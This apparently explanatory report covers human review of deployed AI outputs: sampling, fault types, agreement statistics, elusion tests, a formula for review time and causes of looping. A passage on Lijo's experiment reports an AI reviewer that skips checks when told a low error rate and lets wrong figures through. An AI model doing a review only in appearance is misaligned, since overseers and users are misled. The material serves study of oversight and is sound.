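# Human review of the outputs of deployed AI systems: finding and rejecting faulty and looping results

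## What reviewers of a deployed AI system do

Human reviewers check what a deployed AI system delivers once people rely on it, and they accept, correct or reject the output. The output may be a text, a number, a classification, a forecast or a completed action, such as a sent email. A run is one execution of the system on one task, from the request to the output or to a stop. Many newer systems are agents, which work in steps, call software tools and read what the tools return, so a single run can contain dozens of actions before anything reaches a user.

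Outputs still need review after a system has been tested, because it may get a case wrong in use that it got right in testing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, points out that most pre-release tests take place in controlled settings, and that an AI system can respond differently to the same input on different occasions. In *Beyond accuracy*, Yorke (2026) measured this variation by having OpenAI's language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions put to British prime ministers into 21 policy topics. Over five runs with identical settings, the model changed the topic it assigned to 65 of the questions (5.4%) at least once.

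The law sometimes requires review as well. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), the European Union's AI Act calls for human overseers who can notice anomalies, interpret outputs, and override or reverse them, and who stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself.

### Approving, sampling and watching

A reviewer can check an output before anyone uses it, check a sample of outputs afterwards, or watch a run in progress. The timing of the review determines what a rejection can still prevent.

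In some deployments, an output takes effect only after a person approves it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this position a gate. For example, a doctor may have to sign an AI-drafted note before it enters the patient's record, and a note the doctor rejects does no harm. Reviewing every output causes delay and takes a person's attention, which can wear thin. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for assigning responsibility in applications built on language models, cites repeated warnings that approval becomes a formality when reviewers have too much to read or when the output is fluent enough. A reviewer who approves everything prevents no harm, though the signatures look the same as those given after careful review.

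Reviewing a sample of outputs after users have received them can affect only later outputs, when someone adjusts the instructions, retrains the model or withdraws the system. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight university tutors who did this kind of review for three months. The tutors read logged conversations between an AI learning assistant and 159 statistics students, and commented on at least five conversations a week. The lecturer used the tutors' comments to update the assistant only once, and the tutors remained unsure whether their work mattered.

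Reviewing a representative sample can reveal kinds of failure that nobody has yet written a check for, an advantage that approval of selected cases lacks. For this reason, *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for companies, recommends reviewing such a sample regularly, whatever the automated checks' scores. The sample is often small. In a two-month pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI system to draft 7,545 clinic notes and formally rated 356 of them, or 4.7%.

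A person watching a run in progress can stop it before the agent does anything further, but stopping it doesn't restore files the agent has already deleted. The person must also be fast enough to intervene. Baum and Laux give the example of a car's automatic emergency braking, which is over before anyone in the car could correct it.

Programmers seem to rarely watch an agent live. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely did so. The researchers suspect this is because the developers delegated small tasks that finished quickly. Those who did monitor a run relied on indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. One developer reported that redirecting an agent mid-run did not work, and that the only remedy was to stop it, rewrite the request and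 start again. These habits may not be general, because 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and coding agents have changed a good deal since the interviews.

The form of oversight that the developers discussed most was reviewing an agent's code after the agent had finished. If the code has not yet gone into the product, the developer's position is one of approval rather than later inspection, because they can still keep a fault out. Baum and Laux make the same distinction. If an organisation holds a day's decisions overnight and releases them only after a batch review, the reviewer can still prevent each one, however much time has passed. Some agents combine positions, working unattended for most of a run and pausing to ask the user's permission before certain actions.

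Reviewers in the same position may have different authority to act when they find a fault. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (2026) distinguishes between people who only review, those who can intervene, and those who have the final say. It asks organisations to write down whether a reviewer may correct a result, reject it, or stop the system. A reviewer without this authority can only report a fault, even when watching the system live.

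### The faults they look for

A commission error is a false or altered statement. In *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026) tested an AI scribe, a system that turns a consultation into a written record, on 100 simulated interviews about patients' medicines. The scribe made such an error when it recorded that a patient allergic to prawns had no known allergies. If it had marked the allergy field as missing, the researchers would have counted an omission instead.

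An omission leaves out something that the output should contain. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had doctors check summaries written by GPT-4, a model from 2023, against the original notes. One summary did not mention the patient's murmur. Omissions are hard for a reviewer to catch because no suspicious sentence marks them, so the reviewer has to go back to the source and know what belonged in the output. They can also occur because the system's input was incomplete. When Menz and colleagues gave their scribe the audio of the interviews without the video, omissions rose from 10 to 358 out of 2,160 data points. Much of the missing information was on medicine boxes that the patients had shown but not read aloud.

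Stale or misplaced data are facts that were true at another time or belong in another place. One GPT-4 summary gave the patient's final plan as waiting for laboratory results and psychiatric advice. That was the plan when one doctor handed over to another, but the final decision was that the patient could safely go home. A reviewer who only checked whether the plan appeared in the note would have passed the summary.

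Malformed output has the wrong form for whatever has to use it. If a program needs one of Yorke's 21 topic codes and receives a paragraph of discussion, it cannot file the question. Software can detect this fault without having the right answer, so it is the easiest to catch. But correct form doesn't show that the content is correct. Software could read the label in all 6,000 outputs of Yorke's repeated runs, yet in an earlier run of the same setup, about three in ten labels differed from the human coders' labels.

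Finally, a loop is a repetition of text or actions that adds no information and makes no progress. For example, an agent might rerun a failed test without having changed anything.

### Four results of a decision

A reviewer's decision on one output can turn out in four ways. If the output is faulty, flagging it makes a caught error and accepting it makes an escaped error, one that reaches the user. If the output is sound, flagging it is a false alarm and accepting it is a correct acceptance. Suppose that a reviewer goes through 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are faulty (the figures are invented for the arithmetic):

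| | Faulty outputs | Sound outputs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer flags | 40 caught errors | 95 false alarms | 135 |
| Reviewer accepts | 10 escaped errors | 855 correct acceptances | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The catch rate, which statisticians call sensitivity, is the share of faulty outputs that the reviewer flags, here 40/50, or 80%. The false alarm rate, which is one minus the specificity, is the share of sound outputs that the reviewer flags, here 95/950, or 10%. Both rates use the columns of the table. The share of flags that are right uses the top row and is 40/135, or about 30%. Most of the flags are mistaken, even though the reviewer handles nine out of ten sound outputs correctly, because there are nineteen sound outputs for every faulty one.

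The reviewer's overall accuracy does not show any of this. It is (40 + 855)/1,000, or 89.5%, which is lower than the 95% someone would score by accepting every output without reading it.

Write p for the share of outputs that are faulty, c for the catch rate and f for the false alarm rate. Then

share of flags that are right = p × c / (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

Holding c at 80% and f at 10% and letting only p change gives the following:

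| Faulty outputs per 1,000 | Caught errors | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | 80 | 67% |
| 50 | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| 10 | 8 | 99 | 7% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 99.9 | 0.8% |

When the AI system improves, a reviewer's flags become less likely to be correct, even though the reviewer works the same way as before. At 10 faults per 1,000, whoever follows up the flags has to check about 13 to find each real fault. To bring the share of correct flags back to 30%, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 2%.

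The table also gives every fault equal weight, though some can do much more harm than others. Williams and colleagues had a physician score each error in the GPT-4 summaries for potential harm, from 0 to 7. The average was 0.57, but one error scored 6. That summary attributed a patient's vertigo to a likely stroke when the real diagnosis was a migraine. An 80% catch rate is not reassuring if the missed 20% are errors this harmful.

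### When there is no answer to check against

To fill in the table, someone must know which 50 outputs were faulty. In daily work a reviewer sees only the totals on the right, 135 flagged and 865 accepted. Reviewing the flagged outputs again will separate the caught errors from the false alarms, but the 10 escaped errors are among the 865 accepted outputs, which nobody plans to look at again.

To find faulty outputs, reviewers need a reference answer, which is an independently established correct answer or outcome to score an output against. After deployment, such answers are "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable," according to earlier research that Rao and colleagues quote.

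Reviewers can't check a forecast against the outcome until the outcome is known. If a system predicts on Monday how many patients a hospital will admit on Friday, the reference answer arrives on Friday evening, after the hospital has set its staffing. Reviewers can use that answer to score the system's record, but not to decide on Monday whether to use the forecast.

In other work, a correct answer exists, but finding it takes as much work as doing the task. To score their AI scribe, Menz and colleagues needed a pharmacist's own record of each of the 100 interviews, which is the work the scribe is supposed to save. A second pharmacist then checked these records and queried 45 entries, and a third reviewer changed 11 of them. A hospital could do this for a trial, but hardly for every patient.

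Experts sometimes disagree about the right answer. One question in Yorke's set, from a member of Parliament, asked for help for women facing violence from their partners and described a local refuge in financial crisis and women at risk of homelessness. The human coders had filed it under law and crime. Yorke tried eight configurations of GPT-4o, which differed in their instructions and output format. Five gave the same label as the coders, and three labelled it social welfare. Both labels are defensible, so counting the three as errors would reflect the coding scheme more than the system's performance.

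### How far two reviewers agree

Where there is no undisputed answer, an organisation can at least ask whether two reviewers reach the same verdict. The obvious measure is the percentage of cases on which they agree, but two people who flagged outputs at random would agree on some of them too. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

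A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, work through a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians each judge the same 20 recordings of a baby's heart rate during labour:

| | Second doctor: abnormal | Second doctor: normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doctor: abnormal | 6 | 0 | 6 |
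| First doctor: normal | 3 | 11 | 14 |
| Total | 9 | 11 | 20 |

The two doctors agree on 17 of the 20 recordings, so observed agreement is 0.85. The first doctor judges 30% abnormal and the second 45%. If each judged at random in those proportions, both would say "abnormal" in 0.30 × 0.45 of the cases and "normal" in 0.70 × 0.55, which adds up to 0.52. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.52)/(1 − 0.52), or 0.69. Vanbelle and colleagues find it easier to think about disagreements. In this example, the doctors disagree about 31% as often as they would by chance.

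Correcting for chance agreement matters most when faults are rare. If two reviewers each flag 50 of 1,000 outputs, with only 10 flags in common, they agree on 920 outputs, or 92%. Random flagging at the same rate would be expected to produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.16. Of the 90 outputs that at least one reviewer flagged, they disagree on 80.

Judges can have a high kappa and still be wrong, because judges with the same blind spot make the same mistakes. On 191 questions, all eight of Yorke's configurations agreed on a label that differed from the human coders' label. The eight ran on the same underlying model, so their agreement is not independent evidence. Yorke also does not assume that the human coders were right about those 191 questions.

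## Deciding which outputs to check, and for how long

An organisation whose AI system delivers 10,000 outputs a month can have people check all of them, only those that a rule flags as risky, or a random sample. Checking them all at five minutes each would take 833 hours, which is a month's full-time work for about five people. If reviewers check only the flagged outputs, they spend their time where faults are likely but learn nothing about the rest. A random sample represents every kind of output, but it catches few faults. If 1% of outputs are faulty, a sample of 300 will contain about three of the month's 100 faulty outputs.

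### What flags can catch

Some flags come from a statistical risk score, which ranks whole cases by how likely they are to contain an error, and others from an AI system that points to a specific suspect detail. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) compared the two by simulation. SNAP is the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states whose payment errors reach 6% of benefits must pay part of the benefits themselves. Human caseworkers made the decisions under review, but AI outputs pose the same problem of where to send a limited number of reviewers.

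The simulation used 2024 records in which state auditors had already identified the errors. With risk scores alone, reviewers started with the riskiest case. They spent ten minutes on each part they checked, such as earned income, and had a 50% chance of correcting any error in it. With AI flags, reviewers spent five minutes checking each flag and corrected 80% of the flagged errors that were real. In a combined procedure, reviewers checked all the AI flags first and then gave an ordinary review to cases without flags.

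Twenty-seven jurisdictions (states and the District of Columbia) started at or above the 6% threshold. AI flags alone brought 19 of them below it, risk scores alone 25, and the combination 26. Where risk scores alone and the combination both got below the threshold, risk scores alone typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. AI flags alone succeeded in fewer jurisdictions because they could expose only errors visible in the case file. If an applicant never mentions a second job, no document contradicts the application, and only an ordinary review has a chance of finding the error.

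No AI system read a case file in this study. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors it could detect, and that 80% of its flags would be right. Changing the assumption about which kinds of error are detectable moved the result for AI flags alone from 19 jurisdictions to between 14 and 27. The cost advantage of the combination was more robust, but it shrank from seven times to 2.8 times when ordinary reviews succeeded 80% of the time instead of 50%. The cost estimates also exclude building the AI system.

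A flag can also draw attention away from other faults in the same case. In the combined procedure, reviewers checked only the flagged details of a flagged case, which is one reason the District of Columbia missed the target. When they also searched the unflagged parts of those cases, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, usually at a higher cost.

Using the AI system's own confidence to flag outputs takes fewer resources. Yorke tested this on the parliamentary questions that GPT-4o had sorted into topics, using a rule that would send a label to a human reviewer if its score was below 0.99. The score was the highest probability that the model assigned to any valid topic code at one chosen point in its output. The eight configurations were about equally accurate, but the share of labels that the rule flagged ranged from 0.9% to 41.0%.

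The rule was useful in the default configuration. It flagged 36% of the labels, and the unflagged ones matched the human coders' labels 83.6% of the time, compared with 69.6% for all labels, so about two-thirds of the mismatches were among the flagged labels. When the model was configured to reason before answering, the rule flagged only about 11 of 1,200 labels, and the unflagged ones were hardly more accurate than the whole set (68.7% compared with 68.5%). A team that adopted this configuration and kept the old threshold would have unintentionally ended nearly all human review.

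This does not show that reasoning makes a model overconfident, because when the reasoning came first, Yorke's procedure may have taken the score from a point before the final label. Nobody reviewed the flagged labels either, so the study measured how many labels would reach a reviewer, not how many errors the reviewer would catch.

### Estimating what the flags missed

Without reference answers, reviewers can't tell from the flagged outputs alone whether the flagging rule is missing a whole kind of fault. They can find out only by also checking some unflagged outputs, chosen at random. If they pick the ones that look odd, the share of faults they find is a poor guide to the share among the rest.

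Suppose that a rule flags 800 of the month's 10,000 outputs and leaves 9,200. Reviewers check 300 of the 9,200 at random and find that 3 are faulty. That is 1%, so the best estimate is that 92 of the unflagged outputs are faulty. Three is a small number to build on, however. The exact 95% interval, a method from 1934, runs from the error rate at which a sample of 300 would contain three or more faults only 2.5% of the time to the rate at which it would contain three or fewer only 2.5% of the time. Here those rates are 0.21% and 2.9%, so the number of faulty outputs could be anywhere from 19 to 266. (The usual shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a lower end of −0.1%, which is impossible.)

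The same sample gives a rough estimate of the share of faults that the flags catch. If reviewers confirm 240 faults among the 800 flagged outputs, the flags caught 240 of about 332 faults, or 72%. Given the interval, the figure could be anywhere from 47% to 93%. Halving that uncertainty would take about four times as many checks. These figures count only the faults that reviewers recognise, and correcting for the ones they overlook requires other data.

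Lawyers in the United States call this procedure an elusion test. Parties to a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents from collections that are often too large to read, so they use search terms or software to find them. Roitblat (2007), in *Search and Information Retrieval Science*, introduced the term "elusion" for the share of unretrieved documents that are relevant. In the example above, elusion is 1%. At least one court has found such a test reasonable and proportionate for checking a keyword search, according to the law firm Hunton's *Don't Be Afraid of the Known Unknown*.

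Roitblat recommended using the sample as a pass-or-fail test, following factory quality control. The search passes only if the sample contains no relevant document at all. The sample size depends on the highest elusion one would tolerate and on how confident one wants to be:

sample size = ln(1 − confidence) / ln(1 − highest tolerable rate)

To be 98% confident that elusion is below 2%, a party has to check 194 documents and find no relevant ones. For 1%, it has to check 390. Neither number depends on the size of the collection.

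A test that fails a search for missing a single relevant document can reject a good search. In a patent dispute between Deal Genius and O2COOL, Deal Genius checked 2,397 of the documents its search had left out and found two that it should have handed over, according to the ruling on the legal website FindLaw. The search would fail a zero-tolerance test, although the two documents were less than 0.1% of the sample. The sample size was probably deliberate, since *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399, which give a margin of two percentage points at 95% confidence. That margin applies to a rate of 50%, which is the worst case. At a rate near 1%, the margin is about 0.4 points.

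The opposite mistake comes from repeating the test. When a search fails, Roitblat would have the party keep revising it and drawing new samples until one is clean. He considered the added risk of error small. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) cites a detailed analysis of how the zero-tolerance test fails under such repetition. If elusion is exactly 2% and the revisions don't lower it, a sample of 194 has a 2% chance of being clean, and the chance that at least one of ten such samples is clean is 18%.

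It also matters which documents the sample can include. In the Deal Genius case, the special master's definition, which the law firm Sidley quotes, covered documents that the search terms had missed and also those that people had read and judged irrelevant. Some parties sample only what nobody has read. In ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, Douglas Forrest works through an invented case with five million documents:

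| | Reviewers marked relevant | Reviewers marked irrelevant | Nobody read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 250,000 | 750,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Relevant documents in the sample | 450 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 40 of 2,000 |
| Estimate of relevant documents | 225,000 | 300,000 | 80,000 |

Someone who sampled only the last column would take the reviewers' decisions as correct and conclude that the search had found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76%. Sampling all three columns gives 225,000 of 605,000, or 37%.

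Forrest has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who tend to benefit from stricter tests, and he chose the numbers. But a real comparison shows a gap of similar size. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that the law firm Redgrave had 24 people review a set of 45,004 documents with the help of software. A sample of the set-aside documents implied that they had found 100% of the relevant ones. A random sample of the whole set, which one expert judged without seeing the earlier decisions, put the figure at 64%. The first sample had left out the relevant documents that reviewers wrongly marked as irrelevant. The random sample contained only 73 relevant documents, so the 64% is uncertain by about 11 points either way, and the expert later changed his mind about ten more. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain the gap.

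For an AI system, the random sample should therefore include outputs that a reviewer accepted, as well as those that no rule flagged.

### How long to check one output

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, gives a formula for how long a reviewer should spend checking an output. The formula builds on search theory, which B. O. Koopman set out for the US Navy in 1946.

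Suppose that an output is faulty with probability q. If there is a fault, the reviewer needs κ minutes on average to find it (this κ has nothing to do with Cohen's kappa). Under Koopman's detection law, someone who looks steadily, with no better idea of where the fault is, finds it within V minutes with

probability = 1 − exp(−V/κ)

When κ is 5, five minutes of checking finds 63% of faults, ten minutes 86% and twenty minutes 98%. Each extra minute finds fewer faults than the one before because fewer remain.

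A fault that the reviewer finds takes R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs somebody c minutes later on, so finding it saves c − R minutes. In the first minute, the chance of finding a fault is about q/κ, and the average saving is therefore q(c − R)/κ minutes. Checking pays only if that is more than the minute it costs, which means that q must be above

q† = κ/(c − R)

Above that rate, the reviewer should continue until another minute would save no more than a minute. The saving shrinks in proportion to exp(−V/κ), so the best time to stop is

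V = κ ln(q/q†)

In Lijo's example, κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is 600, so an escaped error causes ten hours of work. The threshold q† is then 5/590, or 0.85%. If the AI system gets 5% of outputs wrong, the reviewer should check each one for 5 × ln(5/0.85), or about 8.9 minutes. Checking, repairs and the work caused by escaped errors then take an average of 14.4 minutes per output, compared with 30 if nobody checks. If the system gets only 0.5% wrong, the reviewer should not check at all. Accepting everything leads to an average of 3 minutes of work per output, and an 8.9-minute check would raise that to 9.4.

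The same formula at four error rates gives:

| Faulty outputs | Best checking time | Share of faults found | Escaped errors per 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 8.5 |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 8.5 |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 8.5 |
| 0.5% | none | none | 5 |

The last column stays at 8.5 until checking stops. When the AI system improves from 20% faulty outputs to 2%, a reviewer who follows the formula spends less time on each output and lets through as many errors as before, so users notice no difference in quality. They would notice an improvement if the reviewer still spent 15.8 minutes on each output, but by this calculation the extra time would not be worth it.

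Making faults easier to find reduces escaped errors. For example, if showing the source beside each figure halves κ to 2.5 minutes, q† falls to 0.42% and escaped errors fall to 4.2 per 1,000.

The formula depends heavily on c, which Lijo does not try to measure and which many organisations won't know. If an escaped error wastes one hour instead of ten, the threshold rises to 10%, and even the system with 5% faulty outputs is not worth checking.

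The formula also assumes that an output has at most one fault that matters, that repairs always work, and that the reviewer knows the error rate and raises no false alarms. It assumes the reviewer sets a time in advance and uses all of it, even after finding a fault. For a reviewer who stops at the first find, Lijo calculates 6.0 escaped errors per 1,000 outputs when 30% are faulty, 7.7 when 10% are and 8.4 when 2% are, so a better AI system leads to slightly more escaped errors. If detection doesn't follow Koopman's curve, the best review time no longer depends on the logarithm of the error rate, and the number of escaped errors is no longer constant. If an output has few enough details for the reviewer to check them all, a full check may catch every fault.

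### When the reviewer trusts the system too much

A reviewer who thinks the system is better than it is will spend too little time checking. Suppose the reviewer believes 2% of outputs are faulty when the true figure is 20%. According to the table, they will spend 4.3 minutes on each output instead of 15.8, and will find 58% of the faults instead of 96%. Escaped errors rise from 8.5 per 1,000 outputs to 85.

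The reviewer appears to save about 12 minutes per output, including repairs that never happen. Once somebody has dealt with the extra escaped errors, the net result is a loss of about 33 minutes. If the reviewer underestimates the error rate by a factor of m but still does some checking, the loss is

κ(m − 1 − ln m)

Overestimating the error rate does less harm than underestimating it. A reviewer who overestimates it tenfold wastes only 7 minutes per output. The exact amounts depend on Koopman's curve, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who expects fewer faults never checks longer or catches more faults than one who expects more.

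Lijo tested this on AI models acting as reviewers, so the results are not direct evidence about people, who have been studied separately. The reviewer was Claude Sonnet 5.5, a language model from Anthropic. It checked short briefs, each with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and some briefs contained one planted error. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, and nine lookups covered a whole brief. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 600 minutes, so a full check, at 27 minutes, saved time on average if more than 4.5% of the briefs were faulty.

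When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked more as the rate rose, but without the gradual increase that the formula predicts. In 96% of reviews, it made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of reviews. At 5%, close to the break-even point, it checked every line in 54% of reviews, and at 10% and above it did so in all of them.

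Lijo tested over-trust with 40 briefs at a true error rate of 30%. When the reviewer's instructions gave that rate, no wrong figure got through. When they gave a rate of 3%, the reviewer looked nothing up in 29 of the 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Using the times that the instructions assigned to checks and errors, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to errors that got through.

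Lijo repeated the test with an added instruction to treat claims about the drafter's record as unverified, but this did little to help. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the reviewing model described the 3% figure as unverified and then checked nothing, and 17.5% of the briefs still went out with a wrong figure. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews in which it looked up a line that exposed the error, so the false reassurance did harm by stopping it from looking.

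The experiment tested one AI model on one kind of task, and the model was following prices given in its instructions. A reviewer with no stated price for an escaped error might behave differently, and planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones.

### When checking can stop

By Lijo's formula, a reviewer can stop checking once the error rate is below q†. But the reviewer can learn the error rate only by checking. The calculation is the same as for the zero-tolerance elusion test, with q† as the highest tolerable rate. If the true rate were q†, the chance that k outputs in a row would all be sound is (1 − q†)^k. That chance falls to 5% when

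k ≈ 3/q†

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 0.85% threshold in the earlier example, the exact number is 352 outputs, all checked and all sound. For a threshold of 0.1%, it is about 3,000. A reviewer who wants to allow for one faulty output has to decide that in advance and check about 4.7/q† outputs, or about 560 in the example.

These checks have to be more thorough than ordinary ones. An 8.9-minute check finds 83% of faults, so 352 clean checks of that length would only show that the error rate is below about 1.0%, and the threshold is lower than that. Clean checks justify stopping only for the kind of task that the reviewer checked. If the provider replaces the underlying model, the reviewer has to start the count again.

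In Lijo's experiment, the AI model that drafted the briefs made no errors of its own in 140 briefs, which puts its error rate below 2.1% with 95% confidence. Checking was worthwhile only above a break-even error rate of 4.5%, so about 67 clean briefs would have been enough to justify stopping. But the 140 briefs covered only 20 sets of company accounts, so they are weaker evidence than 140 unrelated briefs would be. The conclusion also depends on the hours lost to each missed error. If that were 100 hours instead of ten, the break-even rate would fall to 0.45%, and it would take more than 660 clean briefs to justify stopping.

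## Recognising and stopping a loop

In August 2025, users of Gemini, Google's language model, posted screenshots in which it failed at a programming task and then wrote "I am a disgrace" dozens of times. Logan Kilpatrick, a product manager at Google, replied on X that this was "an annoying infinite looping bug" and that the company was working on a fix, but he did not explain the cause. For a reviewer, the fault is the repetition, since the later copies add nothing to the first. Most of the public attention went instead to the words, which read like despair.

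Repeated text like this is easy to see, but some loops, such as repeated tool calls, can be easy to miss on a quick reading. *DeLoop* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for the next unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it had not yet marked that server as visited. It did useful work between the first and second searches, so the three searches were not all consecutive in the log.

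An agent can also alternate between two actions, such as applying a filter and removing it. Two agents can do this together, for instance when one drafts a text, the other asks for a change, and the first restores the earlier draft. Each step differs from the one before, so a reviewer who compares only consecutive steps will miss the repetition.

The hardest loop to recognise is one in which the model rewords the same point without making progress. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small reasoning model (a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers), handled a contest problem about two-letter words. The model worked out again and again that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order, then got stuck on one statement of this fact and repeated it until the end. Rewording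 without progress can therefore be an early stage of a verbatim loop, which even a simple rule would catch.

### Why a model repeats text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Loops are most common at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token.

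Pipis and colleagues tested several models on problems from a US school mathematics contest. At temperature 0, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its answers. Its developers had trained it on answers from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which looped in only 4%. If it had learned to imitate QwQ-32B perfectly, it would loop no more often, so the researchers attribute the extra looping to imperfect learning.

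Their Proposition 3.1 shows how imperfect learning can produce a loop. Suppose that the training text contains n kinds of situation, all equally common, and that each has its own correct next step. In every situation the text takes the correct step with probability 1 − p. Otherwise it takes an easy step that is the same everywhere, such as restating a known fact. A model that can't tell the situations apart can learn only how often each step occurs overall, so it assigns these probabilities:

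easy step: p

each of the n correct steps: (1 − p)/n

When p is 30%, the correct step appears 70% of the time in the training text. If the model confuses five situations, it divides that 70% among their five correct steps, so the one it needs gets 14%. The easy step, restating the fact, keeps its 30% and becomes the most probable. At temperature 0 the model restates the fact, faces the same choice, and restates it again. Confusing three situations would be enough to cause this loop, because each correct step would get about 23%.

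Raising the temperature T replaces each probability q with q^(1/T) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This brings the probabilities closer together. In the example with five situations, and assuming that every wrong choice leads back to the same point, the effect is as follows:

| Temperature | Probability of the easy step | Probability of the correct step | Average tries until the correct step |
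|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | never reached |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 10 |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 7 |

At temperature 1, a model that had learned the situations properly would need 1.4 tries on average. No temperature brings the confused model close to that, because even a random choice among the six steps picks the correct one only 17% of the time. Pipis and colleagues saw a similar limit in real models. At high temperatures, the small OpenThinker3 models mostly stopped looping but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher model.

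Loops can also arise when no step is hard to learn. If several next steps are about equally good, a small error in learning biases the model towards one of them, and the same error tends to recur when a similar choice comes up later. OpenThinker3-1.5B showed something like this on a problem about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22. Several times, it made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and restarted the analysis. Repetition also reinforces itself, because a model assigns a higher probability to continuing a passage the more often it has repeated it.

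The researchers demonstrated both mechanisms by training small models on an artificial path-finding task. They acknowledge that this task doesn't capture the full complexity of real reasoning models, so the explanation is plausible but not settled.

### Why an agent repeats actions

An agent chooses each step from the record of its earlier ones. That record may be too long for the model to take in at once, so the software around the agent often replaces older steps with a summary. Chen and colleagues measured how this summarising affects loops. They used CodeGym, a collection of coding problems turned into tasks that an agent solves by calling tools.

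Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba, looped in 29.0% of runs when it had its full history. The share rose to 51.0% when the software summarised any history longer than 8,192 tokens, to 57.3% with a limit of 4,096 tokens and to 64.7% with a limit of 2,048.

To test whether the missing record was responsible, the researchers sampled the agent's next action at each of 300 points, eight times with its most recent call in the record and eight times without it. The agent repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the record included it and in 48.8% when it did not.

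Lost records are only part of the cause. With the 4,096-token limit, 25.2% of runs repeated a call that was still in the model's context word for word. Summaries that explicitly listed past actions helped little or not at all, and between 52.0% and 62.7% of those runs looped. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, looped in about 44% of runs with or without summaries.

The experiments also used very tight limits. A limit of 4,096 tokens allows only a few pages of text, and the researchers lowered it to 1,400 for the Gemini models because most runs would otherwise have ended before the software summarised anything. An agent with room for a much longer history will lose its record less often, and the size of the effect for such agents is unknown.

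### Software that lets a loop continue

A model that repeats itself does limited damage if the program around it has a bound, a fixed limit on steps, time or cost that ends the run whatever the model does. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Do Not Stop*, searched the code of 6,549 public agent projects for places where a bound was missing. Their scanner reported 74 possible cases. Two of the researchers checked each one by hand, and the team confirmed 68 in 47 projects:

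| What repeats without a bound | Confirmed cases |
|---|---|
| Retries after an error or a rejected result | 17 |
| Tool calls | 16 |
| Conversation between several agents | 14 |
| A workflow that returns to an earlier step | 9 |
| Messages that start the agent again | 7 |
| Agents that run, delegate to or evaluate other agents | 5 |

The 47 projects are 0.7% of those searched. This is probably an undercount, since the scanner finds only faults visible in the code and discards doubtful cases. However, a missing bound means only that a program could run indefinitely, and it may never have done so.

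One confirmed case was in a customer-service assistant published by the chip maker NVIDIA. When the model returned an empty answer, the program added a message telling it to respond with a real output and called it again. Nothing limited the number of attempts, and each one made the message history longer. In another project, a planner kept calling the model, also without a limit, until it returned a plan that the program could read and accept.

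Common agent frameworks already offer limits on loops, such as max_iterations in LangChain, recursion_limit in LangGraph, max_turns in OpenAI's Agents SDK and max_iter in CrewAI. Hou and colleagues found that developers leave them out, switch them off or put them in the wrong place. For example, limiting an agent to ten turns doesn't stop a loop if a second program evaluates the agent's work and restarts it after every rejection, because the count begins again each time. The second program also needs its own limit. If it allows five attempts, the agent can take at most 50 turns.

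A stopping condition that depends on the model's output also fails to bound a loop. In 26 of the 68 cases, the run ended only when the model did something such as stop calling tools. A run with that condition won't end if the model gets stuck calling them.

AI coding agents don't reliably find missing bounds. Hou and colleagues gave an agent three minutes per project, and it found 50 of the 68 cases but also raised many false alarms. A reviewer can instead ask the developers where each bound is set and what it covers, and test it with a tool that always returns an error. If the run doesn't stop by itself, it has no working bound.

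### Rules for detecting a loop

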